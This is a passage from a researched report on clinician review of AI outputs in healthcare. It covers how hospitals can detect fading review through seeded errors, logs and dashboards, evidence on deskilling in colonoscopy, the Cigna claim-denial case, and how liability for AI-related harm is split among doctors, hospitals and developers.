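Step-by-step reasoning did best, perhaps because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan. She can reject "the mass is in the left lung" more easily than a bare diagnosis. The list of five didn't clearly help, although it looks more like good medical practice.

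Some of the benefit may come from better advice, because the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage over the other two formats became statistically uncertain once Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills. The explanations averaged 189 words, which takes 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That is more time than the one-hour budget above allows for each draft. If a hospital adds explanations without adding time, reviewers may read neither the explanation nor the output properly.

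### Required reasons

Many systems require a clinician to give a reason when she overrides the AI. The record is useful later, but the rule makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. If accepting a draft takes one click and rejecting it means typing for 40 seconds, a reviewer with 30 seconds per draft doesn't have time to reject anything. She may also worry about who will be blamed if the override is wrong.

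A fairer review would require the same small amount of work whether the doctor approves a dose or changes it. For example, the software could require her to enter the patient's latest kidney result and its date first. Unlike ticking a box marked "I have reviewed this", this makes her open the record, and the software can detect an invented number by comparing her entry with the real result.

If the question takes ten seconds to answer, asking it for all 120 drafts takes 20 minutes a day, and doctors will soon copy the number without thinking. It is better to ask it only for the few drugs whose dose depends on kidney function, and to ask about something else, such as allergies or bleeding, when that is the more likely danger.

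## Detecting when checking fades

A hospital that designed its review well and tested it at launch still has to find out whether the review works a year later. It needs separate measures of AI errors, clinicians' care in checking, and their skill at it, because if more errors start reaching patients, the AI may be making more mistakes, clinicians may be checking less carefully, or they may have lost some of the skill that checking requires.

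| What has changed | Example | What to measure | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI or its patients | A supplier's update, or an older group of patients | The AI's error rate on independently checked cases | Fix, restrict or withdraw the AI |
| The amount of checking | Doctors skim letters they used to read | The catch rate on seeded errors | More time, fewer cases or a different screen |
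| The clinicians' skill | A doctor finds fewer growths by herself | Results on cases done without the AI | Regular unaided practice |

An AI can get worse even if nobody modifies it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists possible reasons, including new patients, new devices, new coding systems and a change in how common a disease is. But accuracy also varies from month to month for no important reason, so one bad month is weak evidence that a model has deteriorated. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* gives the example of a COVID-19 diagnostic tool over its first 19 weeks in use. Its score for separating infected from uninfected patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, stayed around 0.70 but varied between 0.66 and 0.74.

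### What the logs show

Most clinical software can record when a clinician opened an output, what she changed and when she signed it. These logs take almost no effort to collect and cover every case, but nearly everything in them could have either an innocent or a worrying explanation.

| What the log shows | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Less time on each output | Clinicians are skimming | They have learned where the mistakes usually are |
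| Fewer edits | They leave errors in | The drafts are better, or doctors no longer polish the style |
| Fewer overrides | They accept wrong advice | The model has improved, or they make fewer wrong overrides |
| Agreement close to 100% | They approve everything | The AI now gets only easy cases |
| Large differences between reviewers | Some approve without checking | They see different kinds of patients |

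Review time is most informative when it is very short. A 180-word letter takes 45 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs it after five seconds hasn't read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that she did, because she may have left the letter open while she answered the phone. A hospital should therefore track the share of outputs signed too quickly for anyone to have read them, and pay less attention to the average review time.

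An agreement rate is more informative when the hospital knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose independent checks show that 5% of the AI's outputs contain an error, but clinicians change only 0.5% of all outputs. Even if every change corrects an error, clinicians are catching only a tenth of the errors.

Differences between reviewers are useful because improvements in the model can't explain them. If the software assigns draft letters at random and one doctor corrects eight in a hundred while her colleague corrects none, the quality of the drafts isn't the reason. The hospital should count only clinical changes, such as correcting a dose or adding a missing follow-up test, because a simple count of edits would make a doctor who rewrites every greeting look very thorough.

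### Two explanations for fewer corrections

Suppose an AI drafts 2,000 discharge letters a month. In the first month, 10% of the drafts contain an error and doctors catch 60% of those errors, so the log records 120 corrections that month. Six months later, the monthly count is 60. The numbers below are invented, and they leave out cases where doctors wrongly change a correct draft.

| | At launch | Later, if the AI has improved | Later, if checking has faded |
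|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Corrections in the log | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that reach patients | 80 | 40 | 140 |

The log is identical in the last two columns, so the hospital could not tell from the log alone whether half as many errors are reaching patients as at launch or 75% more.

A seeded-error test can show whether the AI has improved or doctors' checking has faded, provided the hospital plants enough errors for a reliable estimate. If doctors still catch about 60% of the planted errors, the AI has probably improved. If they catch 30%, checking has faded.

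The hospital can also use a blind second review, in which a second clinician reads the records behind a random sample of letters without knowing what the AI wrote or what the first clinician changed. Someone else then compares her findings with the drafts, which gives the AI's error rate, and with the signed letters, which gives the share of errors the first clinician left uncorrected. In a sample of 200 signed letters, the hospital would expect about four errors if the AI had improved and 14 if checking had faded.

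Each method covers a weakness in the other. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own, whereas a blind review uses real errors. But the second clinician in a blind review will miss some of those errors, while the hospital knows exactly how many errors it planted.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of time records revealing a cursory review comes from health insurance. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. ProPublica based this on company documents and interviews with former Cigna officials. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) adds that one medical director reportedly rejected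 60,000 claims in a month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 60,000 denials take 20 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 3,000 hours, about four times the number of hours in a month. Skill or experience can't explain these recorded times, because nobody can open and read a patient's file in a second.

The case concerned decisions about payment, not treatment, and the software applied rules rather than using a modern AI model. Cigna used the software, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), to identify claims that didn't meet certain requirements, and doctors then signed off on the denials in large numbers. The company called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, it described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payment for common, relatively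 low-cost tests and treatments and "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". It also said this kind of review is standard in the industry.

When the rules can't settle whether the insurer pays for a test, 1.2 seconds isn't enough time for a doctor to supply what is missing. Cigna may be right that many of these claims were simple, but a doctor's signature adds nothing to a decision the rules can settle alone.

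Customers sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". The judge dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the software hadn't evaluated their claims, but let the case continue. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations are plausible. On 12 August 2026 another plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two named plaintiffs. A second *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that depositions still had to be coordinated with a similar class action in Connecticut. Three years after the reporting, the California case was still at the evidence-gathering stage, with no ruling on whether the reviews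 were lawful.

### What happens to checking over time

Cigna's doctors may never have reviewed these claims properly, so the case isn't evidence of automation drift. Drift is very plausible, since the operators Bainbridge described stopped monitoring equipment that had long worked well. But nobody seems to have published figures on how often the same clinicians edit AI-drafted notes or messages over several years. Live pilots of drafted replies found heavy editing, but pilots mostly show how people treat a new tool.

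Studies of AI scribes do little to fill this gap because they mostly measured other things. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a project that monitored 20 clinicians over 8,527 consultations. The project recorded documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A randomised trial of two scribes with 238 physicians reported occasional inaccuracies but had no systematic way to characterise them. Neither project measured how many errors the notes contained, so neither could show whether doctors were catching fewer of them.

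The closest thing to a time series comes from Penda Health, where clinicians left far fewer red alerts unresolved once colleagues coached them. This shows that attention doesn't have to decline, but Penda's staff were working hard to improve it during a study. Data from a year after the coaching stopped would be more useful.

Individual doctors don't have to wait for such research. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that a clinician write her own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the AI's. Comparing the two can reveal what the AI regularly leaves out, such as a patient's home situation or what he thinks is causing his illness. It also keeps her in practice at writing notes, so a hospital that collects the results learns something about clinicians' skill too.

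According to *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations held between therapy sessions, it is impractical for clinicians to review every message because tired reviewers make errors, and occasional, unplanned review is likely to miss important failures. The paper's test of a working system is whether reviewers' findings lead to changes, such as new decision thresholds or different replies from the AI. This is a good test because reviewers whose reports nobody acts on will probably check less carefully.

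It also counts growing agreement between automated and human evaluation as a good sign. This sign is riskier because agreement can grow when the automated grader learns from the clinicians or when the clinicians start copying the grader. Reviewers can avoid this problem by grading each conversation before they see the automated result.

#### The review of 12 deployments

Many hospitals may not be looking for drift. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the AI after launch. In response, the researchers proposed a six-point checklist covering a tool from design to maintenance.

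This finding does not fully support Yesil's headline. A paper about how well a model performed may not mention a committee that meets every month to discuss it. Doctors in these projects may also have continued to check each output. But the studies report no organised way to collect what those doctors noticed, so if ten of them each corrected the same mistake once, perhaps nobody would realise that the AI was repeating it.

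*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after launch in 2024, but most of those hospitals did not continuously check for changes in performance. Even a hospital that monitors its model closely may not measure whether the people who review its output still catch errors.

### Whether clinicians lose their own skill

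The main evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the live video.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Sánchez gives the figures, which cover 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 examinations:

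| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio of 0.69.

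The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the result. Sánchez mentions longer-term trends, seasonal variation and a change in the mix of patients. The last seems especially important because, once a clinic has AI, doctors may choose which patients to examine without it. If those patients are younger or healthier, they will have fewer adenomas. Statistical adjustment helps only with differences the researchers recorded. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians' unaided performance falls after they use AI.

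#### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a rougher measure than the adenoma rate because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

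| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The small remaining gain among the inexperienced doctors almost disappeared after adjusting for differences in their patients, who were older in the last phase and had different reasons for the examination.

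This doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. Three of the six did worse after the AI and three did better. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 colonoscopies in the last phase, so their individual results mean very little.

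The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. They cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was running. A doctor used to waiting for a box to appear might search less widely on days without AI, even though she can recognise as much as before, and then return to searching widely within weeks.

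If so, the Polish result is more relevant to most hospitals, which don't plan to take the AI away. They need to know how a doctor who uses it every day performs during an outage, or how well she can judge its output for herself. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it and may have had no dependence to recover from.

Two further studies offer weak evidence against deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues that followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced AI. The doctors' detection rates without AI held steady, and those who already found the most adenomas kept improving. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss caused by the AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and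 colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better in their own colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it, but it compared only six people.

Deskilling in colonoscopy therefore looks possible but unproven, and a single hospital would struggle to detect it. The hospital would need roughly 800 unaided examinations before introducing the AI and another 800 after to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22%. It could switch the AI off for a random one in ten patients and pool the results over a year or more, though those patients would lose whatever benefit the AI offers. All these studies concern spotting growths on a video. Nobody has shown that their findings apply to doctors who check drafted letters or prescriptions, where the skill at risk is remembering what should be there.

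### A monthly dashboard

Research gives hospitals little guidance on which monitoring results should make them act. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024) calls the evidence on specific monitoring methods sparse, and *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* treats the choice of metrics that should trigger action as an open question. It also recommends measuring over-reliance and deskilling alongside accuracy. Meanwhile, hospitals have to set their own thresholds, and they should do so before seeing the results, because a busy department can easily find a reason to tolerate a bad month.

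This invented example uses the same hospital as before, with 2,000 AI-drafted discharge letters a month. The software assigns the letters at random to 20 doctors, who review about 100 each. A colleague does a blind second review of 200 letters a month. Doctors also write one letter in 20 themselves before they see the draft. It is now the ninth month.

| Measure | At launch | This month | Threshold |
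|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an important error | 20 of 200 | 19 of 200 | 29 or more |
| Signed letters with an important error | 8 of 200 | 11 of 200 | 14 or more |
| Seeded errors caught, last three months | 60 of 100 | **41 of 100** | Fewer than 50 |
| Letters with a clinical correction | 120 of 2,000 | **80 of 2,000** | Fewer than 100 |
| Letters signed within 15 seconds | 2% | **14%** | More than 5% |
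| Doctors who corrected nothing all month | 0 of 20 | **4 of 20** | 2 or more |
| Unaided letters with an important error, last three months | 24 of 300 | 26 of 300 | 34 or more |
| Cases of serious harm traced to a letter | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The figures in bold have crossed their thresholds. Doctors are making a third fewer corrections, although the AI's error rate is almost the same as at launch. The letters they write themselves are about as good as before, so there is no sign that they have lost the skill. They are checking the drafts less. About 190 of the month's drafts contain an error and doctors corrected 80, so roughly 110 errors reached patients or their GPs, up from 80 at launch.

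The second row covers those same errors but hasn't crossed its threshold. A sample of 200 letters is too small to reliably distinguish 11 errors from eight, and a hospital that tracked only this figure might have taken several more months to notice the problem. The four doctors who corrected nothing are stronger evidence that checking has faded, because at the launch rate of six corrections per 100 letters, a doctor would have about a one in 500 chance of a month with none.

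**Setting the thresholds.** Most count thresholds are about two standard deviations from the launch figure. The hospital expects 20 errors in 200 drafts, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2, so the threshold is 29. An AI that hasn't changed will reach 29 by chance in about 3% of months. If its true error rate rises from 10% to 15%, it will reach 29 in about six months out of ten. Four such thresholds could together raise a false alarm in up to one month in ten, so the hospital should normally investigate a crossing before shutting the system down. A launch figure based on several months would make all the thresholds more reliable.

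Serious harm is different because one case is enough to act on. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) distinguishes a model's statistical performance from what happens to patients, which it considers harder to measure but more important. A hospital has to link each letter to later events, such as a readmission after a wrong dose. Otherwise, the last row will stay at zero even when patients are harmed.

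**Acting on them.** The response depends on which measure has moved:

- If only the logs have changed, run an extra seeded-error test within two weeks and leave the system as it is until the results arrive.
- If the catch rate is below 50%, give doctors fewer letters or more time, and test again the next month.
- If the drafts have got worse, ask the supplier what changed and limit the AI to the kinds of letter it still handles well.
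- If the catch rate is below 30%, or the drafts and the checking have both got worse, have doctors write the letters themselves until someone has fixed the problem.
- If a letter causes serious harm, stop the AI from drafting that kind of letter the same day.
- If doctors' unaided letters have got worse, increase the share they write first from one in 20 to one in five.

Liu and Liu propose a similar rule for AI that can act. When the conditions that justified the AI's authority no longer hold, the hospital should withhold the action, lower the AI's level of autonomy or suspend it. Lowering its autonomy makes sense if the AI has got worse, but can backfire if checking has faded. An AI that is no longer allowed to send renewals by itself will send all of them to the reviewers who have stopped reading them.

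Someone also needs the power to carry out these steps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes a template for radiology that gives senior radiologists and safety staff authority to restrict or suspend the AI and require retraining. It also lists ways a dashboard can fail, such as incomplete logs and averages that hide serious errors. If most of the planted errors that doctors missed in the example were omissions, the hospital should deal with those first, perhaps by listing the patient's allergies and outstanding tests beside each draft.

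The department should avoid using these figures to discipline individual doctors. If a doctor knows that her manager counts corrections, she can change a few words in every tenth letter. If he tracks how long she spends on each letter, she can leave it open without reading it. The log would then look normal again within a month, while the catch rate on seeded errors stayed at 41%.

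## Assigning responsibility for harm

A patient injured by an error that the reviewer missed may sue. Suppose a hospital's AI drafts a prescription for a blood thinner, using a kidney test from three months ago. The patient, a 78-year-old man, had healthy kidneys then, but they have since got so much worse that the usual dose is now too high. A doctor who has 30 seconds to review each draft approves it. A week later the patient has a bleed in the brain, and he can no longer live alone.

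This invented case is close to one that worries the AMA. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) reports the AMA's concern that an AI may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. Here the doctor could have checked the kidney result against the new one in the record, but finding it would have taken longer than she had.

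### What the doctor, hospital and developer owe

In the United States, the patient would probably start with a malpractice claim against the doctor. He would have to prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor in her field, and that this caused his injury. A careful doctor checks kidney function before prescribing this drug, so neither the AI's advice nor a busy schedule gives her much of a defence. Her insurer would normally pay, but it would have to report the payment to a national database that hospitals check before letting a doctor practise there.

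The hospital can be liable in two ways. It usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, although many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. It may also have been negligent itself, for example by giving clinicians only 30 seconds to review each draft or by failing to connect the AI to current test results.

If a hospital tests its reviewers with planted errors, the results could become evidence against it. If the hospital knew that its reviewers caught only 41 of 100 planted errors and changed nothing, an injured patient's lawyer would want the jury to hear about it. Some hospitals may therefore prefer not to test. American laws that keep certain patient-safety records out of court reduce this problem, but a hospital that never tested its reviewers ought to be in a worse legal position than one that did and acted on the results.

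The developer's main risk is product liability, which concerns the product rather than anyone's conduct. The patient could argue that the design was defective because the software accepted a three-month-old kidney result, or that the developer failed to warn users that it would. But American courts disagree about whether software is a "product". Many states also let the maker of a prescription drug or device meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass the warning on. And the developer will say that the doctor's approval, not the draft, caused the harm.

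Federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that went through the FDA's most demanding form of approval, but it generally doesn't block claims over devices that reached the market through clearance, as many AI devices do.

#### The EU's new rules

A European patient will have an easier claim against the developer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect.

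Under the directive, a developer's liability to the patient doesn't shrink when someone else contributed to the harm, so the developer can't offer the patient less by arguing that the doctor should have caught the error. The developer may still try to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital afterwards. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it, and it is easy to foresee that a hurried doctor will skim a draft.

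National law still governs the doctor's own negligence. The European Commission had proposed a companion directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. Even so, the new directive probably does more than anything in American law to stop a developer from avoiding liability by blaming the doctor who reviewed the AI's output.

### Contracts that shift the cost

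The hospital and the developer will have signed a contract, which may provide that clinicians make all final decisions, cap the developer's liability, or require the hospital to indemnify the developer (pay its losses if a patient sues). The patient did not sign the contract, so he can usually still sue either of them, but the contract determines which of them ends up paying.

Suppose a jury awards him $2 million and divides the blame as in the table. The contract caps the developer's share at one year's fees, $100,000, and the hospital has agreed to cover the rest. All the numbers are invented.

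| | Share of blame | Share of the award | Pays after the contract applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 50% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Hospital | 30% | $600,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Doctor | 20% | $400,000 | $400,000 |

The patient gets the same total either way. Of the three, only the developer can fix the fault for every hospital at once, but it now has a tenth of the financial incentive to do so. A large hospital group may be able to refuse such terms, while a small practice probably has to accept them or do without the product.

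Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's October 2026 liability framework targets these indemnification clauses. Under the EU directive, a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient, but companies can still negotiate how to divide much of the cost among themselves.

### What courts have decided so far

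Courts have decided few cases on clinical AI. The one Bettelheim cites involves fairly simple screening software, but it shows how a clinic and a developer can both end up not being held responsible.

In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a heart-screening clinic in Alabama because his father had died with a congenital heart defect. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, the clinic's staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, which licensed its programme to the clinic. HeartWise's employees entered the measurements into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". A nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson, and his mother testified that he was told, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a heart rhythm problem caused by a congenital condition that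 had thickened his heart muscle.

HeartWise's representative testified that no independent doctor reviewed the data before the company returned its report, because clinical judgment was the clinic's job. One of the clinic's two doctors read the heart tracing and reviewed the report. But he testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died, and he didn't believe that HeartWise ever received the images. The clinic therefore relied on a report that HeartWise had made from the numbers alone, even though the clinic had the images.

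In 2023 the court upheld the dismissal of the negligence claim against the developer, HeartWise, for several reasons, but revived a fraud claim against it because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its programme. HeartWise's brochure had promised to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors on the procedural ground that the lower court had never properly considered them, so it didn't decide whether the doctors had been careless. The outcome was more mixed than Bettelheim suggests in writing that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

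A developer can't count on winning such cases. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that the design of a hospital's ordering software had led staff to schedule a patient's oxygen monitoring for the wrong time. The patient then suffered brain damage. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking about AI in general, though, and in medicine the developer can nearly always point to a professional who made the final decision.

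### Blame for following and blame for overriding

The doctor in the hypothetical case followed incorrect advice, but she could also have been sued for overriding correct advice, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid nodule example.

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | No harm from the decision | She may be blamed for failing to check |
| Doctor overrode it | She may be blamed for ignoring a recorded warning | No harm, and probably nobody notices |

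Liability treats a clinician less fairly when she overrides the AI than when she follows it. If she overrides it and the AI was right, the hospital's log contains a time-stamped warning that the patient's lawyer can show the jury. If the AI was wrong, she has protected the patient but gets no legal credit for it, because there is no lawsuit.

Professional guidance asks physicians to justify their decisions whether they follow an AI's advice or depart from it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) advises that a physician who follows an AI should be prepared to give a rationale, and that simply implementing its advice may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs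 from the advice should document why and be ready to defend the decision if the patient is harmed. Even when nobody can trace how the model reached its answer, the FSMB expects the physician to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of it.

Each demand is sensible, and a doctor who can't explain a prescription shouldn't sign it. But to meet all of them, she needs time to form a view of every output. If she has only 30 seconds per draft, she can meet them only by inventing her reasons afterwards.

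#### What mock jurors think

Experiments suggest that an AI's opinion can change how people judge the same mistake. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults online to judge a radiologist sued for missing a finding on a scan. One group of 652 people read about a brain bleed, and another group of 682 read about lung cancer. The radiologist's mistake was always the same, but participants received different information about the AI. The table shows the share who thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care.

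| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the problem, the share siding against the radiologist was 17 percentage points higher for the bleed and 14 points higher for the cancer than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the problem, the share was only 6 and 2 points lower, differences that could easily be due to chance. A radiologist worried about lawsuits therefore seems to have reason to avoid using AI, because a disagreement hurts her case more than an agreement helps it.

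In the bleed case, people were much more forgiving of a radiologist who had dismissed the AI's flag once they knew that half of its flags were wrong. The effect was smaller in the cancer case and could be due to chance. Keeping good records of an AI's false alarms may therefore help a hospital's doctors in court as well as its patients.

The study can't predict verdicts, because participants read a short description alone, without expert witnesses, a judge's instructions or other jurors to argue with. It also covers only missed findings, so it can't show what happens to a radiologist who follows a false alarm and orders a harmful biopsy. If radiologists believe that jurors punish only ignored flags, they'll order more follow-up tests, and with a tool like the one in the last row, half the flags they act on will be false alarms.

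In an earlier experiment on treatment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, participants did not judge physicians less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard care than for accepting it.

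Jurors thus often saw following the AI as the safer choice. That might help the doctor who approved the blood thinner, since the draft gave the usual dose. The patient's lawyer would reply that the usual dose isn't standard care for a man whose kidneys are failing.

### The clinician as a crumple zone

Some critics conclude that clinician review mainly gives everyone else someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though their control panel had misled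 them about whether a valve was closed.

Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (2024). A clinician who signs off on an AI's recommendation may draw liability away from the company that made the AI, as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. Suing the doctor is the familiar route, and the patient doesn't have to explain to a court how a model works.

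Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2026 that "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and that it depends on doctors being able to reliably correct complex software while caring for patients. Price, a legal scholar, makes a similar argument in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026). In his view, regulators and hospitals can do some of the work of making AI safe, but much of it falls to the clinician with the patient. He writes that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

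*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh, 2026), a *Lancet* viewpoint, makes the most radical version of this criticism, calling this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance". Lack of time is only one of its reasons. AI can also spread existing inequities on a much larger scale, and a single reviewer is badly placed to notice harm to one group of patients. If a model underestimates pain in older black women, for example, a doctor who sees two such patients a week may find nothing odd about either case. More time per case wouldn't fix that, but someone who compared results across thousands of patients might see it. The viewpoint adds that in poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, relying on constant human review may even increase the risk.

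Contracts, professional guidance and the mock-juror studies all support the critics' claim that review can move blame towards the clinician, but there are too few court decisions to show how often clinicians end up paying. The critics' other claim, that review adds no safety, is too strong as a general rule. The primary care physicians in Biro's test caught only a third of the wrong drafts. That doesn't justify making them guarantee the result, but it's better for patients than no review.

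### Why patients may want a named person

Defenders of clinician responsibility reply that somebody has to answer to the patient. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) argues that patients will keep relying on physicians for the "accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) points out that a licensed physician can be examined, disciplined and asked to explain her choice, while a company can only be fined or lose its licence for a decision that software made.

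There are good reasons to hold the doctor who signs a prescription responsible for it. A family that wants to know why a man got the wrong dose shouldn't have to sue a software company to find out. The family can also complain about the doctor to a medical board without first proving a financial loss. And a doctor who knows she will have to explain a prescription has a reason to read it, which she might not have if her name weren't on it.

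The argument for holding a doctor responsible is stronger for making her explain the harm than for making her pay for it. She could have a duty to tell the family what happened even if the developer paid the compensation. A board could also discipline her for approving AI drafts without reading them, whoever covered the costs. Many arguments about "responsibility" treat these duties as one, so a good reason to have a doctor explain a decision is mistaken for a reason to make her pay for harm caused by software she didn't design.

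Fear of a lawsuit also improves care only when the doctor can act on it. She may slow down if she controls her own schedule, but if the hospital sets the pace, she will have 30 seconds for each draft however frightened she is.

### Four ways to assign liability

Most proposals for changing the law fit one of the four approaches in the table, which applies each to the patient with the blood thinner.

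| Approach | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the physician responsible | Mostly the doctor | She may have had no time to check |
| Share liability according to control | Each party, for the part it controlled | Slow and expensive to prove |
| Make hospitals or developers answer for compulsory or autonomous AI | The hospital or developer, if the doctor had no real choice | Companies can add a reviewer to avoid it |
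| License AI systems | The licensed company, if its AI acted alone | The licence may be too easy to get |

The FSMB's 2024 policy is the clearest example of the first approach. It makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for using AI and would hold her accountable for any harm. This is partly because medical boards regulate physicians and have no power over tools, so a physician is the only person they can hold to account. The policy also calls for more scrutiny as a tool's functions come closer to practising medicine. The most autonomous tools would therefore get the most scrutiny, even though they may have no physician for a board to scrutinise.

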